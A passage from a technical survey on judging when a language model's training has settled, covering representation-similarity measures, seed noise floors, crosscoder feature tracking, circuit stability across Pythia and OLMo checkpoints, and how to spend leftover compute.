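$$R^2 = 1-\min_M\frac{\lVert YM-X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}.$$

In the example, predicting the earlier activity from the later activity gives 1, because the old direction is still there. Predicting the later activity from the earlier activity gives about 0.01, because most of the later activity is new. Doing both separates what the layer has lost from what it has gained. The fit needs separate inputs for training and testing, or a layer with many neurons will seem to predict anything.

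Ordinary training can produce directions large enough to dominate the CKA score, even without the deliberate manipulation used in some of these criticisms. The massive activations in Pythia-410m are an example. If the rows of $X$ mix first tokens with later ones, CKA could mostly measure the difference between the two groups. Leaving out the first token helps, as does recomputing the score without the most distant inputs. Nearest-neighbour overlap is another check, since moving 1% of the inputs leaves most neighbours of the other 99% in place.

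Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of measure should matter less for networks that solve hard tasks with little spare capacity. Suppose a linear map plus a constant exactly relates the activations of two networks at each of two adjacent layers. Then every neuron in the first layer whose nonlinearity the task uses must match a single neuron in the other network, up to scaling. If the task requires at least 300 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, at least 30% of them match. They also derive approximate versions of this result.

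This is a good reason to expect agreement between measures in compact networks. It is a weaker reason for large models with spare capacity, and Qian and Pehlevan's penalty did lead networks to different solutions of standard tasks. It also doesn't help determine whether a particular CKA score is high enough to count as a linear match.

### Noise floors from repeated runs

Repeated training runs show how much representations vary for reasons other than further learning. *PolyPythias* adds 45 runs to the Pythia suite, with nine new seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed changes the initial weights and the composition of the batches. The runs provide about 7,000 new checkpoints and are one of the few public resources for measuring this variation throughout training.

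Its main measure of representational change uses probes for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech. A probe's weights span a subspace of the activation space, and the angle between the subspaces of two successive checkpoints measures how far the representation of that task has rotated. The angle rises until about step 1,000, stays high until step 10,000 and then falls to around 20 degrees by the end of training. The probes' scores had mostly levelled off by step 10,000.

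Part of the 20-degree angle between neighbouring checkpoints at the end of the run may be noise from training the two probes separately, so the model may have changed less than the angle suggests. Fitting several probes to one checkpoint would show how much of the angle is noise. The angle also roughly follows the learning-rate schedule, so its decline is weak evidence that the model had less left to learn.

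Models trained with different seeds also give different answers. *PolyPythias* measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On multiple-choice questions, kappa between seeds settles at about 0.5, which corresponds to 62.5% identical answers if there are four equally popular options. But each model's agreement with its own final answers keeps rising until the end of training.

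Differences between full runs like these set too high a floor for deciding whether one run has stopped changing, because two of its checkpoints can be far more alike than two runs with different seeds and still differ by something the model has just learned. Branches from the checkpoint under test, as described in the first section, give the right floor. Full runs with different seeds are useful for checking whether a result is specific to one run.

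*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) compares French biomedical text models layer by layer using $1-\mathrm{CKA}$. As a noise floor, it also reports this value for two models trained the same way, with the same data order but different seeds. The seed affects only which words training hides and which neurons it temporarily switches off. The design is easy to copy, but a run whose data order also varies needs a higher floor. The paper uses 64-bit arithmetic, a sensible precaution when measuring small differences from 1.

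### Expansion and compression in language models

Li and colleagues followed the representation of the last token in a text through the training of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. They summarized its variance with the effective rank,

$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of variance along the $i$-th principal direction. Two equal directions give a rank of 2. The two directions in the earlier example, with squared lengths of 100 and 1, give 1.06.

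The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases:

- During the learning-rate warmup, the representation collapsed onto a few directions.
- It then expanded, with the effective rank growing two- to threefold. In the Pythia models, predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data.
- Finally it contracted, keeping variance along its largest directions and losing it along others. Most of the Pythia models' improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in this phase.

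The phases also appeared in intermediate layers, and OLMo-2-7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training. Effective rank is therefore a poor stopping signal by itself. Its curve is flat at the turning point between expansion and contraction, just before the model improves at recalling facts. Effective rank also can't detect when training replaces one direction with another. In the earlier example, it is 1.06 both before and after training replaces the second direction.

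A representation that has settled during pretraining may start to change again in the next stage of training. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on example answers or human preferences expanded its representation, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards contracted it.

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar expansion and compression in OLMo 2, using a different method. It estimates how much information the activations carry about the preceding text and how much about the text that follows. The ratio of the second to the first measures how well the model has discarded what it doesn't need for prediction. In the 7-billion-weight model, compression began as the loss started to level off, and the 32-billion-weight model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-weight model completed the expansion but then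 oscillated and slowly moved away from the ideal ratio.

So the loss levelled off during a new phase of reorganization in the two larger models. Conklin and colleagues suggest that developers could stop pretraining when the ratio stops improving, but they leave testing this to future work. The rule would probably have ended the smallest model's training soon after the expansion, whether or not the model was still learning useful things. The ratio correlates with benchmark performance across 47 finished models ($r=0.52$), but that is weak support for using it to decide when to stop a single run.

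In 2024, Ebadulla and colleagues proposed using their similarity index to stop training when representations settle. The index compares all pairwise distances between inputs after scaling each representation by its longest activation vector. In networks that classify the nodes of a graph, the difference between each epoch's representations and the final epoch's became small as test accuracy stopped rising. But that difference has to reach zero at the final epoch of any run, and someone deciding whether to stop doesn't have the final epoch to compare with. The experiment therefore supports using the index to describe finished runs, but not to decide when to stop.

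Similarity scores can still reveal differences that don't show up in the loss. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained language models with 254 million weights on about 100 billion tokens of text, after first training some of them on formal logic or simple formal languages. The logic and formal-language models finished with the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss), 11.074, but the logic model averaged 87.4% on 17 elementary tasks and the formal-language model 80.3%. CKA showed that the logic model's middle layers differed most from those of a model trained only on ordinary text. This correlation doesn't establish that the difference in those layers caused the better scores.

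### From similarity to a causal test

If every measure shows that a layer has barely changed, that is evidence that the arrangement of the reference inputs in that layer is nearly the same. The network may still compute a different function, even on those inputs.

For example, the two-neuron network from the first section outputs $3\cdot1-5=-2$ at $x=1$. If the two neurons swap activations while their outgoing weights stay the same, the output becomes $3\cdot5-1=14$. CCA, CKA, Procrustes similarity and neighbour overlap still give a perfect score, because reordering neurons doesn't affect them. Ignoring a rotation is justified only if the next layer has compensated for it, and none of these measures takes the next layer into account.

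One way to test how much the rest of the network relies on particular directions is to remove them and measure how the output changes. When Raghu and colleagues restricted a layer of an image classifier to its 25 most important SVCCA directions out of 512, accuracy hardly changed. Li and colleagues found that in the language models they tested, the 50 largest directions were nearly useless by themselves. A few shared directions may thus be enough to sort images into ten classes but far from enough to answer science questions, so the importance of a direction needs to be tested in the model being studied.

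For two checkpoints from one run, a transplant tests the change itself:

1. Run the reference inputs through the earlier checkpoint up to the chosen layer.
2. Feed those activations into the remaining layers of the later checkpoint.
3. Compare the outputs with the later checkpoint's normal outputs, both overall and by groups of examples.
4. If they differ by more than the noise floor, fit a rotation and a single scale factor between the two representations on separate inputs, apply them to the transplanted activations, and repeat the comparison.

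If the transplant works without the rotation, the later layers can use the old representation directly. If it works only with the rotation, the layer has changed, but the later layers had compensated for the change. If it fails both times, the later layers depend on something that the old representation lacks or encodes differently, even if the CKA is high. The map should start as no more than a rotation and a scale factor, because a more flexible map could perform part of the missing computation itself.

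## Following features and circuits across checkpoints

A transplant can show that a layer has changed in a way that affects the output, but not what the layer now does differently. To find out, researchers follow smaller pieces of the network across checkpoints. Some follow features, which are directions in activation space that respond to an identifiable property of the input, such as plural nouns. Others follow circuits, which are small subgraphs that are enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on one task.

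### One dictionary for all checkpoints

The standard way to find features in a single model is to train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of thousands of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of only a few of them. With several checkpoints, one could train an autoencoder on each and match the features. But autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn partly different features, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out, so a feature from one checkpoint that has no match in another checkpoint's autoencoder may still exist in that checkpoint.

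A crosscoder avoids the matching by fitting one dictionary to all checkpoints at once:

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t E_t\,a_t(x)+b\Big),\qquad \hat a_t(x)=D_t f(x)+c_t.$$

Here $a_t(x)$ is the activation vector of checkpoint $t$ on a token $x$ in its context, and $\hat a_t(x)$ is the crosscoder's approximation of it. The encoders $E_t$ combine the activations of all checkpoints into a single list $f(x)$ of every feature's strength on that token. The function $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero, and $b$ and $c_t$ are constants. Each checkpoint has its own decoder $D_t$, whose column $d_{i,t}$ is the direction of feature $i$ at that checkpoint.

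Training the crosscoder minimizes

$$\sum_t\lVert a_t(x)-\hat a_t(x)\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_t\sum_i\Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert d_{i,t}\rVert\big),$$

where $\Omega$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the crosscoder must economize on features. If a feature doesn't help to approximate some checkpoint, a long $d_{i,t}$ only adds to the second term, so training shrinks it toward zero. The decoder norm $\lVert d_{i,t}\rVert$ is therefore a sign of whether the feature is present at checkpoint $t$.

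Suppose a feature for plural nouns has a strength of 2 on the word "keys" and decoder norms of 0, 0.5 and 1 at three checkpoints. It adds nothing to the first checkpoint's activations, a vector of length 1 to the second's, and a vector of length 2 to the third's. If the cosine between its decoder directions at the second and third checkpoints is 0.5, its direction has also turned by 60 degrees.

Doubling all of a feature's decoder norms and halving its strength leaves the fit unchanged, so *Learning to Read Out* interprets only the shape of a feature's norm curve across checkpoints, not its height. Larger activations can also raise many features' curves together, unless one first rescales the activations at every checkpoint. Because all checkpoints share one list of feature strengths, a feature that starts responding to different inputs will usually look like one feature fading and another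 emerging.

### Features in Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. They first checked whether a feature's decoder norm at a checkpoint indicates that the feature is present there. For each feature in a smaller crosscoder, they trained a probe on every checkpoint to predict when the feature is active. The probes' errors fell as the decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87. Because the probes don't use the decoders, this is good evidence that the norm indicates presence.

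Some features existed in the random initial weights and gradually decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Feature directions in Pythia-160M also changed most around this step. A typical feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly orthogonal to its direction afterwards. Directions then changed more slowly, and the final ones remained clearly similar to those soon after step 1,000.

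Other methods give similar results. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) matched separate autoencoders across seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and found that most features that appeared or disappeared did so before step 10,000. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tested how well a dictionary carries over between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a 70-million-weight Pythia model. The share of variance explained by the transferred dictionary was −0.86, worse than always predicting the average activation. Applying a single rotation to the whole space raised the share to 0.73, compared with 0.91 for a dictionary on its own checkpoint. So much of the drift between those steps was a shared rotation, which the Procrustes distance of the previous section would ignore.

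Ge and colleagues also report that most features persist, with a decoder norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This result depends heavily on which checkpoints they used. Of the 32, 20 came before step 10,000, four between steps 14,000 and 34,000, and eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present at 21 checkpoints, or 66%, so features that formed around then had to last almost to the end to pass 60%. A feature that formed after step 10,000 could be present at 38% of the checkpoints at most, even if it never disappeared.

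The last eight checkpoints cover two thirds of training and are about 13,700 steps apart. The crosscoder would miss a feature that appeared and vanished between two of them. It probably also favours early features, because 20 of the 32 terms in its reconstruction error come from the first 7% of training.

Even so, new features kept forming well into the larger model's run. Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out features of known types in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a repeated sequence, formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that depend on the wider context. Someone who declared the representation finished at step 50,000, a third of the way through, would have missed some of these later features. Few checkpoints were sampled late in the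 run, so it is hard to tell how many features formed in the last third.

### Features that change after accuracy levels off

A feature can be present without affecting the task of interest. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured each feature's effect on subject–verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are". The indirect effect of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$, $\mathrm{IE}_{i,t}$, is how far the model's preference for the correct word falls when the feature's strength is zero. They estimated this from gradients and divided it by the total over checkpoints:

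$$\mathrm{RelIE}_{i,t}=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_{i,t}|}{\sum_s|\mathrm{IE}_{i,s}|}.$$

A feature that matters equally at three checkpoints scores 0.33 at each.

They trained crosscoders on groups of three checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion weights: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. Using only three checkpoints keeps the computation small, at about 12 hours per group on one A100 GPU. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed noticeably, plus the final one. One Pythia group contained the checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

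| Property the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed stable. Many of the 100 most important features mattered at both of the later checkpoints, but others mattered almost exclusively at one. In OLMo, features for more abstract grammatical categories kept emerging between 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, while accuracy was mostly flat. BLOOM's accuracy was similar at 55 and 341 billion tokens, but at the later checkpoint its languages shared more of their most important features, especially languages in the Latin script.

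Late in training, RelIE can change even when a feature's role doesn't, because the indirect effect is a difference between logits. If further training merely triples all logits, every effect triples too, and a feature with an unchanged role would score 0.25 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.75 at the later one. Dividing each checkpoint's effects by its typical logit margin would correct for this. But scaling can't explain scores as extreme as 0.01 and 0.99, or features that lose importance.

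The timing of the changes is more uncertain. Four billion tokens is 1.4% of Pythia's training, and this group has no checkpoint between that point and the end. The results are strong evidence that features change after accuracy levels off, but they don't show whether the changes came soon afterwards or near the end of training.

### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit describes how parts of the model work together on a task. The parts are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. An edge connects two parts if the output of one feeds into the other.

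Finding a circuit starts with a pair of prompts. In the indirect-object task, the clean prompt might be "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Anna gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Tom". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Anna" with "Tom", so the correct answer becomes "Anna". Activation patching tests an edge directly by running the clean prompt with the corrupted activation sent along that edge, then measuring how much the preference for "Tom" falls. Each edge needs a separate run, which is too slow for thousands of edges and many checkpoints.

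Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For an edge from part $u$ to part $v$, the score is

$$\big(a_u(x')-a_u(x)\big)^\top\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial h_v},$$

where $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one, $a_u$ the output of $u$, $h_v$ the input to $v$, and $m$ the preference for the correct answer. The first factor is how much the message changes, and the second is how sensitive the answer is to it. A gradient at a single point can be close to zero even if a large change would matter. A variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, therefore averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts.

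A set of high-scoring edges may not be enough for the task. The faithfulness test checks this by leaving those edges unchanged and sending corrupted activations along all the others. If the full model's logit for "Tom" is 3 higher than for the alternative and the criterion is 80%, the circuit must keep a gap of at least 2.4.

### Heads that trade roles

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of circuits over a full training run. The study used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the full model's performance at each of 154 checkpoints, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The four tasks were identifying an indirect object, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, and completing a year so that a war ends after it began.

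Models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of text, and the heads that support it appeared at about the same time. Performance then stayed roughly stable while individual heads changed. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began to copy the correct name into the answer after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Toward the end of the run, head 9 of layer 5 stopped predicting the next item in sequences such as numbers and weekdays, while head 0 of layer 11 became better at it.

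To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out the indirect-object circuit at the end of training. It has three steps:

1. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the other name into the answer, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

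For each step of the circuit, the researchers disabled the heads responsible and divided the effect by that of disabling every part of the model that could influence the same step. They repeated this at earlier checkpoints, for models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. Once the circuit had formed, the ratios stayed stable, generally above 50% and above 70% for the last step. They did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles.

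This is good evidence for a stable algorithm on one task, but weaker evidence about other tasks, because Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm over training only on the indirect-object task. They also derived the steps from the final model, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition, so if the model used a different method earlier, it could show up only as a low ratio.

The circuits' membership was less stable. Tigges and colleagues compared circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 20 parts that share 15, for example, have an overlap of 15/25, or 0.6. Parts kept entering and leaving throughout training, although each circuit gradually came to resemble its final version. Larger models had more stable circuits. The pronoun circuit changed significantly even late in training.

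### Later studies of the same question

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject–verb agreement down to single neurons, in Pythia-1B and in ten Pythia-410M runs with different seeds. At each checkpoint, they ranked the neurons active at the subject and looked for the smallest group that passed two tests:

- Replacing the group's activations with their averages removes at least half of the preference for the correct verb.
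- Swapping them with those from the matching sentence, in which the subject has the other number, moves the preference at least halfway to that sentence's.

The models had learned agreement by step 2,000. The groups then shrank in most runs and levelled off about halfway through training. In Pythia-1B, the group had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. These sizes are approximate, because Yao and colleagues tested only group sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them. The membership was stable, though. All 21 neurons in the group at step 18,000 had been in the earlier group, and 18 were still in the final one.

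The attention heads changed more. Two heads carried the subject's number to the verb early in training, and a third head did so later. Some of the neurons stayed in use but sent their information through the third head. Pythia-1B's behaviour also changed slightly, with accuracy falling from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end, or by about 8 of 192 sentence pairs.

Induction heads show a similar turnover. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) identified them by where they attend, at about ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses only part of its weights for each token. The first induction heads to form had an overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33 with the final set. Some of the early heads ended up attending mostly to the first token, and disabling them no longer mattered. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and disabling them still hurt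 induction. Judging by attention patterns alone therefore overstates how many heads the model stopped using.

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) traced which attention heads and feed-forward layers contribute to OLMo-7B's answers in factual recall. Feed-forward layers kept their roles better than attention heads. The heads that contributed only to particular answers had an overlap of 0.2 between the final model and the last checkpoint before it. But that checkpoint came after 838 billion tokens and the final model after 2,731 billion. The low overlap therefore shows substantial change over more than two thirds of training, but it isn't evidence of a sudden change at the end.

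### The last stage of training

Many recent models finish training with a short stage, called an anneal, on carefully selected data while the learning rate falls. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. Eight came from the main run of about 4 trillion tokens, and two came from separate anneals of about 51 billion tokens each.

They found a circuit for every prompt by taking the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest EAP-IG scores, and measured how consistent these circuits were across the prompts of one task. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and $S$ contains the parts that appear in at least 95% of the circuits, the measure is

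$$\text{Reuse}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Reuse compares prompts at one checkpoint rather than comparing checkpoints. A change in reuse means that at least some circuits have changed, but reuse could stay constant even if every circuit changed.

Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and most of its decline came before 399 billion tokens. Reuse on indirect objects was between 19% and 26% for the rest of the main run and 7% after the anneals. Each circuit has 27 parts, so the number common to nearly all prompts fell from between five and seven to about two. A larger version of the shared circuit also became less important. Over most of the main run, removing it lowered accuracy more than removing random parts did, by 50% to 70% of the original accuracy. After the anneals, this difference fell to between 9% and 13%.

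The annealing stage used little more than 1% of the training tokens, but it changed both what the model could do and how consistently it used its parts. Accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 27% to 60%, and accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 2% to 37%. On a task that asks for the colour of an object in a passage, accuracy rose from 38% to 98%, and reuse also rose.

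*Ghost Heads Across Training* reports a related instability in a larger model, OLMo-3-7B, which it follows through pretraining, mid-training (a later stage on selected data) and reinforcement learning. It measures a head's importance by whether patching the head restores the correct top answer and, separately, by how far patching restores the whole probability distribution. Ghost heads score high on the first measure and near zero on the second. They peak when the training objective shifts, then decay within each phase. During mid-training, the effects of patching become concentrated in a few heads on which both measures agree. Reinforcement learning doesn't bring ghost heads back, even though it also changes the objective.

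A ghost head could arise when two answers are nearly tied. Suppose the correct answer trails by 0.04 logits, and patching a head makes it lead by 0.04. The top answer changes, but the correct answer's probability only rises from 0.49 to 0.51. If all logits then grew tenfold, the same patch would raise the probability from 0.40 to 0.60, and the head would no longer look like a ghost head. Some ghost heads could therefore disappear just because the model became more confident. Checking this would require fitting a temperature before comparing checkpoints.

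### New data or a lower learning rate

The anneals changed the data and lowered the learning rate at the same time, so we can't separate the two effects in the OLMo-2 results. Li and Subramani think the selected data, which resemble the test questions, probably caused the jumps in accuracy. That is plausible, especially for tasks that had been near chance, but lowering the learning rate can also reveal gains from earlier in the run. The ghost-head results have the same problem, because *Olmo 3* (2025) defines its training stages by the data and the learning-rate schedule together.

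Heads in a Pythia model can trade roles even though the model trains on the same collection of text throughout. New data don't always disturb a circuit, either. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) examined a model with 124 million weights that switched from FineWeb to OpenWebText, both collections of web text. The same five induction heads passed the test before and after the switch. But the two collections are similar, and induction is useful for almost any text. A switch from web pages to exam questions could have a larger effect.

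Branching the run separates the causes. Starting from one checkpoint, a developer trains four branches for the same number of steps, with old or new data and with a constant or falling learning rate. The following invented figures give the overlap between each branch's circuit and the original one:

| | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| New data | 0.60 | 0.40 |

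The 0.80 reflects ordinary further training and noise. The falling learning rate alone lowers the overlap by 0.06, and the new data alone lower it by 0.20. Together they lower it by 0.40, which is more than the sum of the two, so each has a larger effect when the other is present. A real experiment would need several data orders in each cell to tell such differences from noise.

### Whether a replaced head counts as change

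A mechanism has stopped changing, as defined in the first section, only if the same parts still do the same jobs, so a replaced head counts as a change even if the algorithm is the same. Whether the change matters depends on the claim someone wants to make. In Pythia-160M, the claim "the model finds the repeated name and copies the other one" held from the time the circuit formed, but "head 6 of layer 4 copies the name" held for only about 9% of the run. Someone who wants to monitor or edit that head needs the second claim to hold.

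Replacing one head with another can also affect behaviour outside the task. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, numbered from 0, so the new sequence head in layer 11 is in the last layer and feeds only into the output. The old head in layer 5 also fed into six later layers. If some other behaviour relied on the old head's output in those layers, it now needs another source, even though the model continues number sequences as well as before.

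An algorithm is also more likely to look stable if it is described vaguely. "The model names the person who was mentioned once" fits every checkpoint that does the task correctly, whatever method it uses. Tigges and colleagues avoided this by testing separate steps. But when the ratio is just above 50%, other parts still account for almost half of a step's effect, and they could change a lot without changing the ratio much.

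The evidence so far suggests that the information in a model is more stable than the attention heads that carry it. Yao and colleagues found that neurons outlasted the heads that carried their information, and Hakimi and colleagues found that feed-forward layers were steadier than heads. The same seems to be true across separate training runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found that heads in the middle layers varied most between seeds, while the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, was comparatively stable. Claims about attention heads therefore probably need rechecking sooner than claims about what information a layer contains.

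### How much of the change comes from the method

Some of the turnover in these studies comes from how researchers find circuits. Li and Subramani applied two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, to the same tasks in five finished models. For the same task and model, the circuits found by the two methods had an average overlap of only 0.23.

| What the comparison changes | Overlap |
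|---|---|
| Data: induction heads before and after a switch of web text | 1.00 |
| Task: EAP-IG circuits for two tasks in one model | 0.56 |
| Time: induction heads at formation and at the end | 0.29–0.33 |
| Method: EAP-IG and relevance patching on one task | 0.23 |
| Time: answer-specific heads in OLMo-7B, at 838 and 2,731 billion tokens | 0.2 |

These figures come from different models and kinds of circuit, so their exact order means little. But changing the method can alter a circuit about as much as most of a training run does. Circuits from two checkpoints are comparable only if the method, prompts and thresholds are the same for both. Using the same method still doesn't ensure that it finds the right parts. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, applied one procedure based on attention patterns to three models and found that the procedure carried over but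 the particular circuits did not.

Using a threshold to choose the heads in a circuit can make the circuit change between checkpoints even when the heads' scores barely change. Suppose a circuit includes every head with a score above 0.100. If one head's score falls from 0.101 to 0.099 and another's rises from 0.099 to 0.101, the first leaves the circuit and the second joins it, although each score changed by only 0.002. Comparing the scores directly avoids this problem.

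Later parts of the network can also distort the scores by compensating for a disabled head. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda found that this compensation was partial and varied widely between prompts. A head can therefore seem to lose importance over training because later layers have become better at compensating, even if the head does what it did before.

Methods can also make a circuit look more stable than it is. In Li and Subramani's experiments, removing the EAP-IG circuit for a task hurt performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the circuits for other tasks. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, which the models seem to need for almost everything. Such blocks will probably stay in the circuit at every checkpoint and keep the overlap between checkpoints high, even if all the task-specific attention heads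 have changed. Reporting the overlap separately for attention heads and MLP blocks shows when this happens.

Finding the circuit twice at the same checkpoint, with different prompts from the same task, shows how much the result varies because of the method. Repeating the search on branches with different data orders adds the variation from training. If the circuits from two checkpoints overlap less than the circuits in either of these comparisons, the circuit has probably changed. One can then run the faithfulness test on the later checkpoint with the earlier circuit. If the earlier circuit still reaches 80% of the model's performance, the parts that dropped out were probably near the threshold or easy to replace. If it fails, but a circuit from a branch at the same training step as the later checkpoint passes, the later model depends on connections that the earlier circuit lacks.

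## Deciding how to spend the remaining compute

Suppose a run's group losses, representations and circuits all look settled, and a third of its planned compute is still unspent. Its developers have five main options:

| Option | Evidence that favours it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The expected gain is worth less than the compute it would take | The tests missed a rare skill |
| Begin learning-rate decay | The loss and the distance from an earlier checkpoint have both levelled off | Training at the high rate was still making hidden gains |
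| Change the data | More of the same text no longer improves a skill that the text rarely exercises | The model forgets other skills |
| Freeze some layers | Those layers have stopped moving away from a fixed earlier checkpoint | The layers may have to move again |
| Start a larger model | The current model has seen far more than 100 tokens per weight | Too little compute remains to train the larger one |

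Developers normally decay the learning rate before stopping a run, because decay can reveal gains that a constant rate hides. They can easily undo the decay if they keep the checkpoint from before it, along with the optimizer's running averages, and continue from there at the high rate.

### Diminishing returns in pretraining

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion weights on 10 to 320 billion tokens of web text. Each model completed its own learning-rate decay, so the comparison is between finished runs. The 1-billion-weight model's average accuracy on six standard tests rose from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion. Doubling the tokens to 160 billion added less than a percentage point. Across model sizes, the gains flattened at about 80 to 160 tokens per weight, whereas a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed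 amount of compute recommends about 20.

The plateau depends on the data and the tests, and a model that gains little from more of the same text can still learn from other text. Qi and colleagues took the 1-billion-weight model at 160 billion tokens, where more web text had almost stopped helping, and trained it on 50 billion further tokens. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems and tested it on school-level ones. Without the extra stage, it solved 6.0% of them. With 50 billion tokens of mathematical text, it solved 19.3%. Replacing 8 billion of those tokens with the original web text raised this to 21.0%. Replacing 1.6 billion lowered it to 16.2%, and replacing 16 billion lowered it to 15.2%. These results are too uneven to identify the best share of web text, but the gain from new data is larger than the differences between mixtures.

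The case for a larger model depends on how much compute is left. Training 4 billion weights on 80 billion tokens takes about as much compute as training 1 billion weights on 320 billion. After the same later stages of training, the larger model solved 11.3% of the mathematics problems and the smaller one 14.1%. Training the larger model on 160 billion tokens took twice as much compute and raised its score to 22.0%. A developer with only enough compute to train the larger model on 80 billion tokens would have done better to keep training the smaller one.

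### Reusing an overtrained model

A larger model doesn't have to start from random weights. Developers can stack copies of a trained model's layers, or widen each layer, and continue from there. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied this and training on new data in more than 450 runs, with models of up to about a billion weights. If the first stage uses $D_1$ tokens and the second $D_2$, the final loss closely follows

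$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\log D_1}+E.$$

More first-stage training gives the second stage a better start, but it also brings the exponent of $D_2$ closer to zero, so each further token helps less. Suppose $\alpha_2=0.2$ and $\alpha_3=0.005$, which are invented values with a realistic ratio. Using ten times as many second-stage tokens then removes 18% of the reducible loss (the part above $E$) after 10 billion first-stage tokens, but only 13% after a trillion.

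The effect was strongest for stacking. Removing the $\alpha_3$ term raised the formula's typical error on held-out runs from 0.0028 to 0.0078, compared with 0.0016 to 0.0021 for a switch to code. The term also improved the fit when the second stage started before any learning-rate decay, so decay is not the whole cause. When Liew and Kato doubled a half-billion-weight model, the stacked model led at small budgets, but a model of the same size trained from scratch eventually overtook it.

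The formula also predicts that a base model with less training will eventually beat one with more. Liew and Kato looked for this with up to about 2,000 tokens per weight, but when they repeated the learning-rate decay with different random seeds, the results varied too much to tell whether it happens. So there is good evidence that long pretraining reduces the benefit of a second stage, but no clear evidence that a less-trained base ends up better. A developer who has the long-trained model has little reason to avoid it, unless the second stage will be long enough to make training from scratch competitive.

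### A draft model's last 45,000 steps

A small model can speed up a large one by predicting its next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. The acceptance length is the average number of predicted tokens that pass each check. In *Osprey*, Bie, Jian and colleagues (2026) built such a draft model by keeping the first two layers of a pretrained language model and training them further on web text. They then adapted the draft model to the large model it would speed up.

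Held-out perplexity levelled off near 37 after about 10,000 steps. Bie and colleagues adapted the checkpoints from steps 10,000 and 55,000 in the same way and compared them:

| | Step 10,000 | Step 55,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 84 billion | 462 billion |
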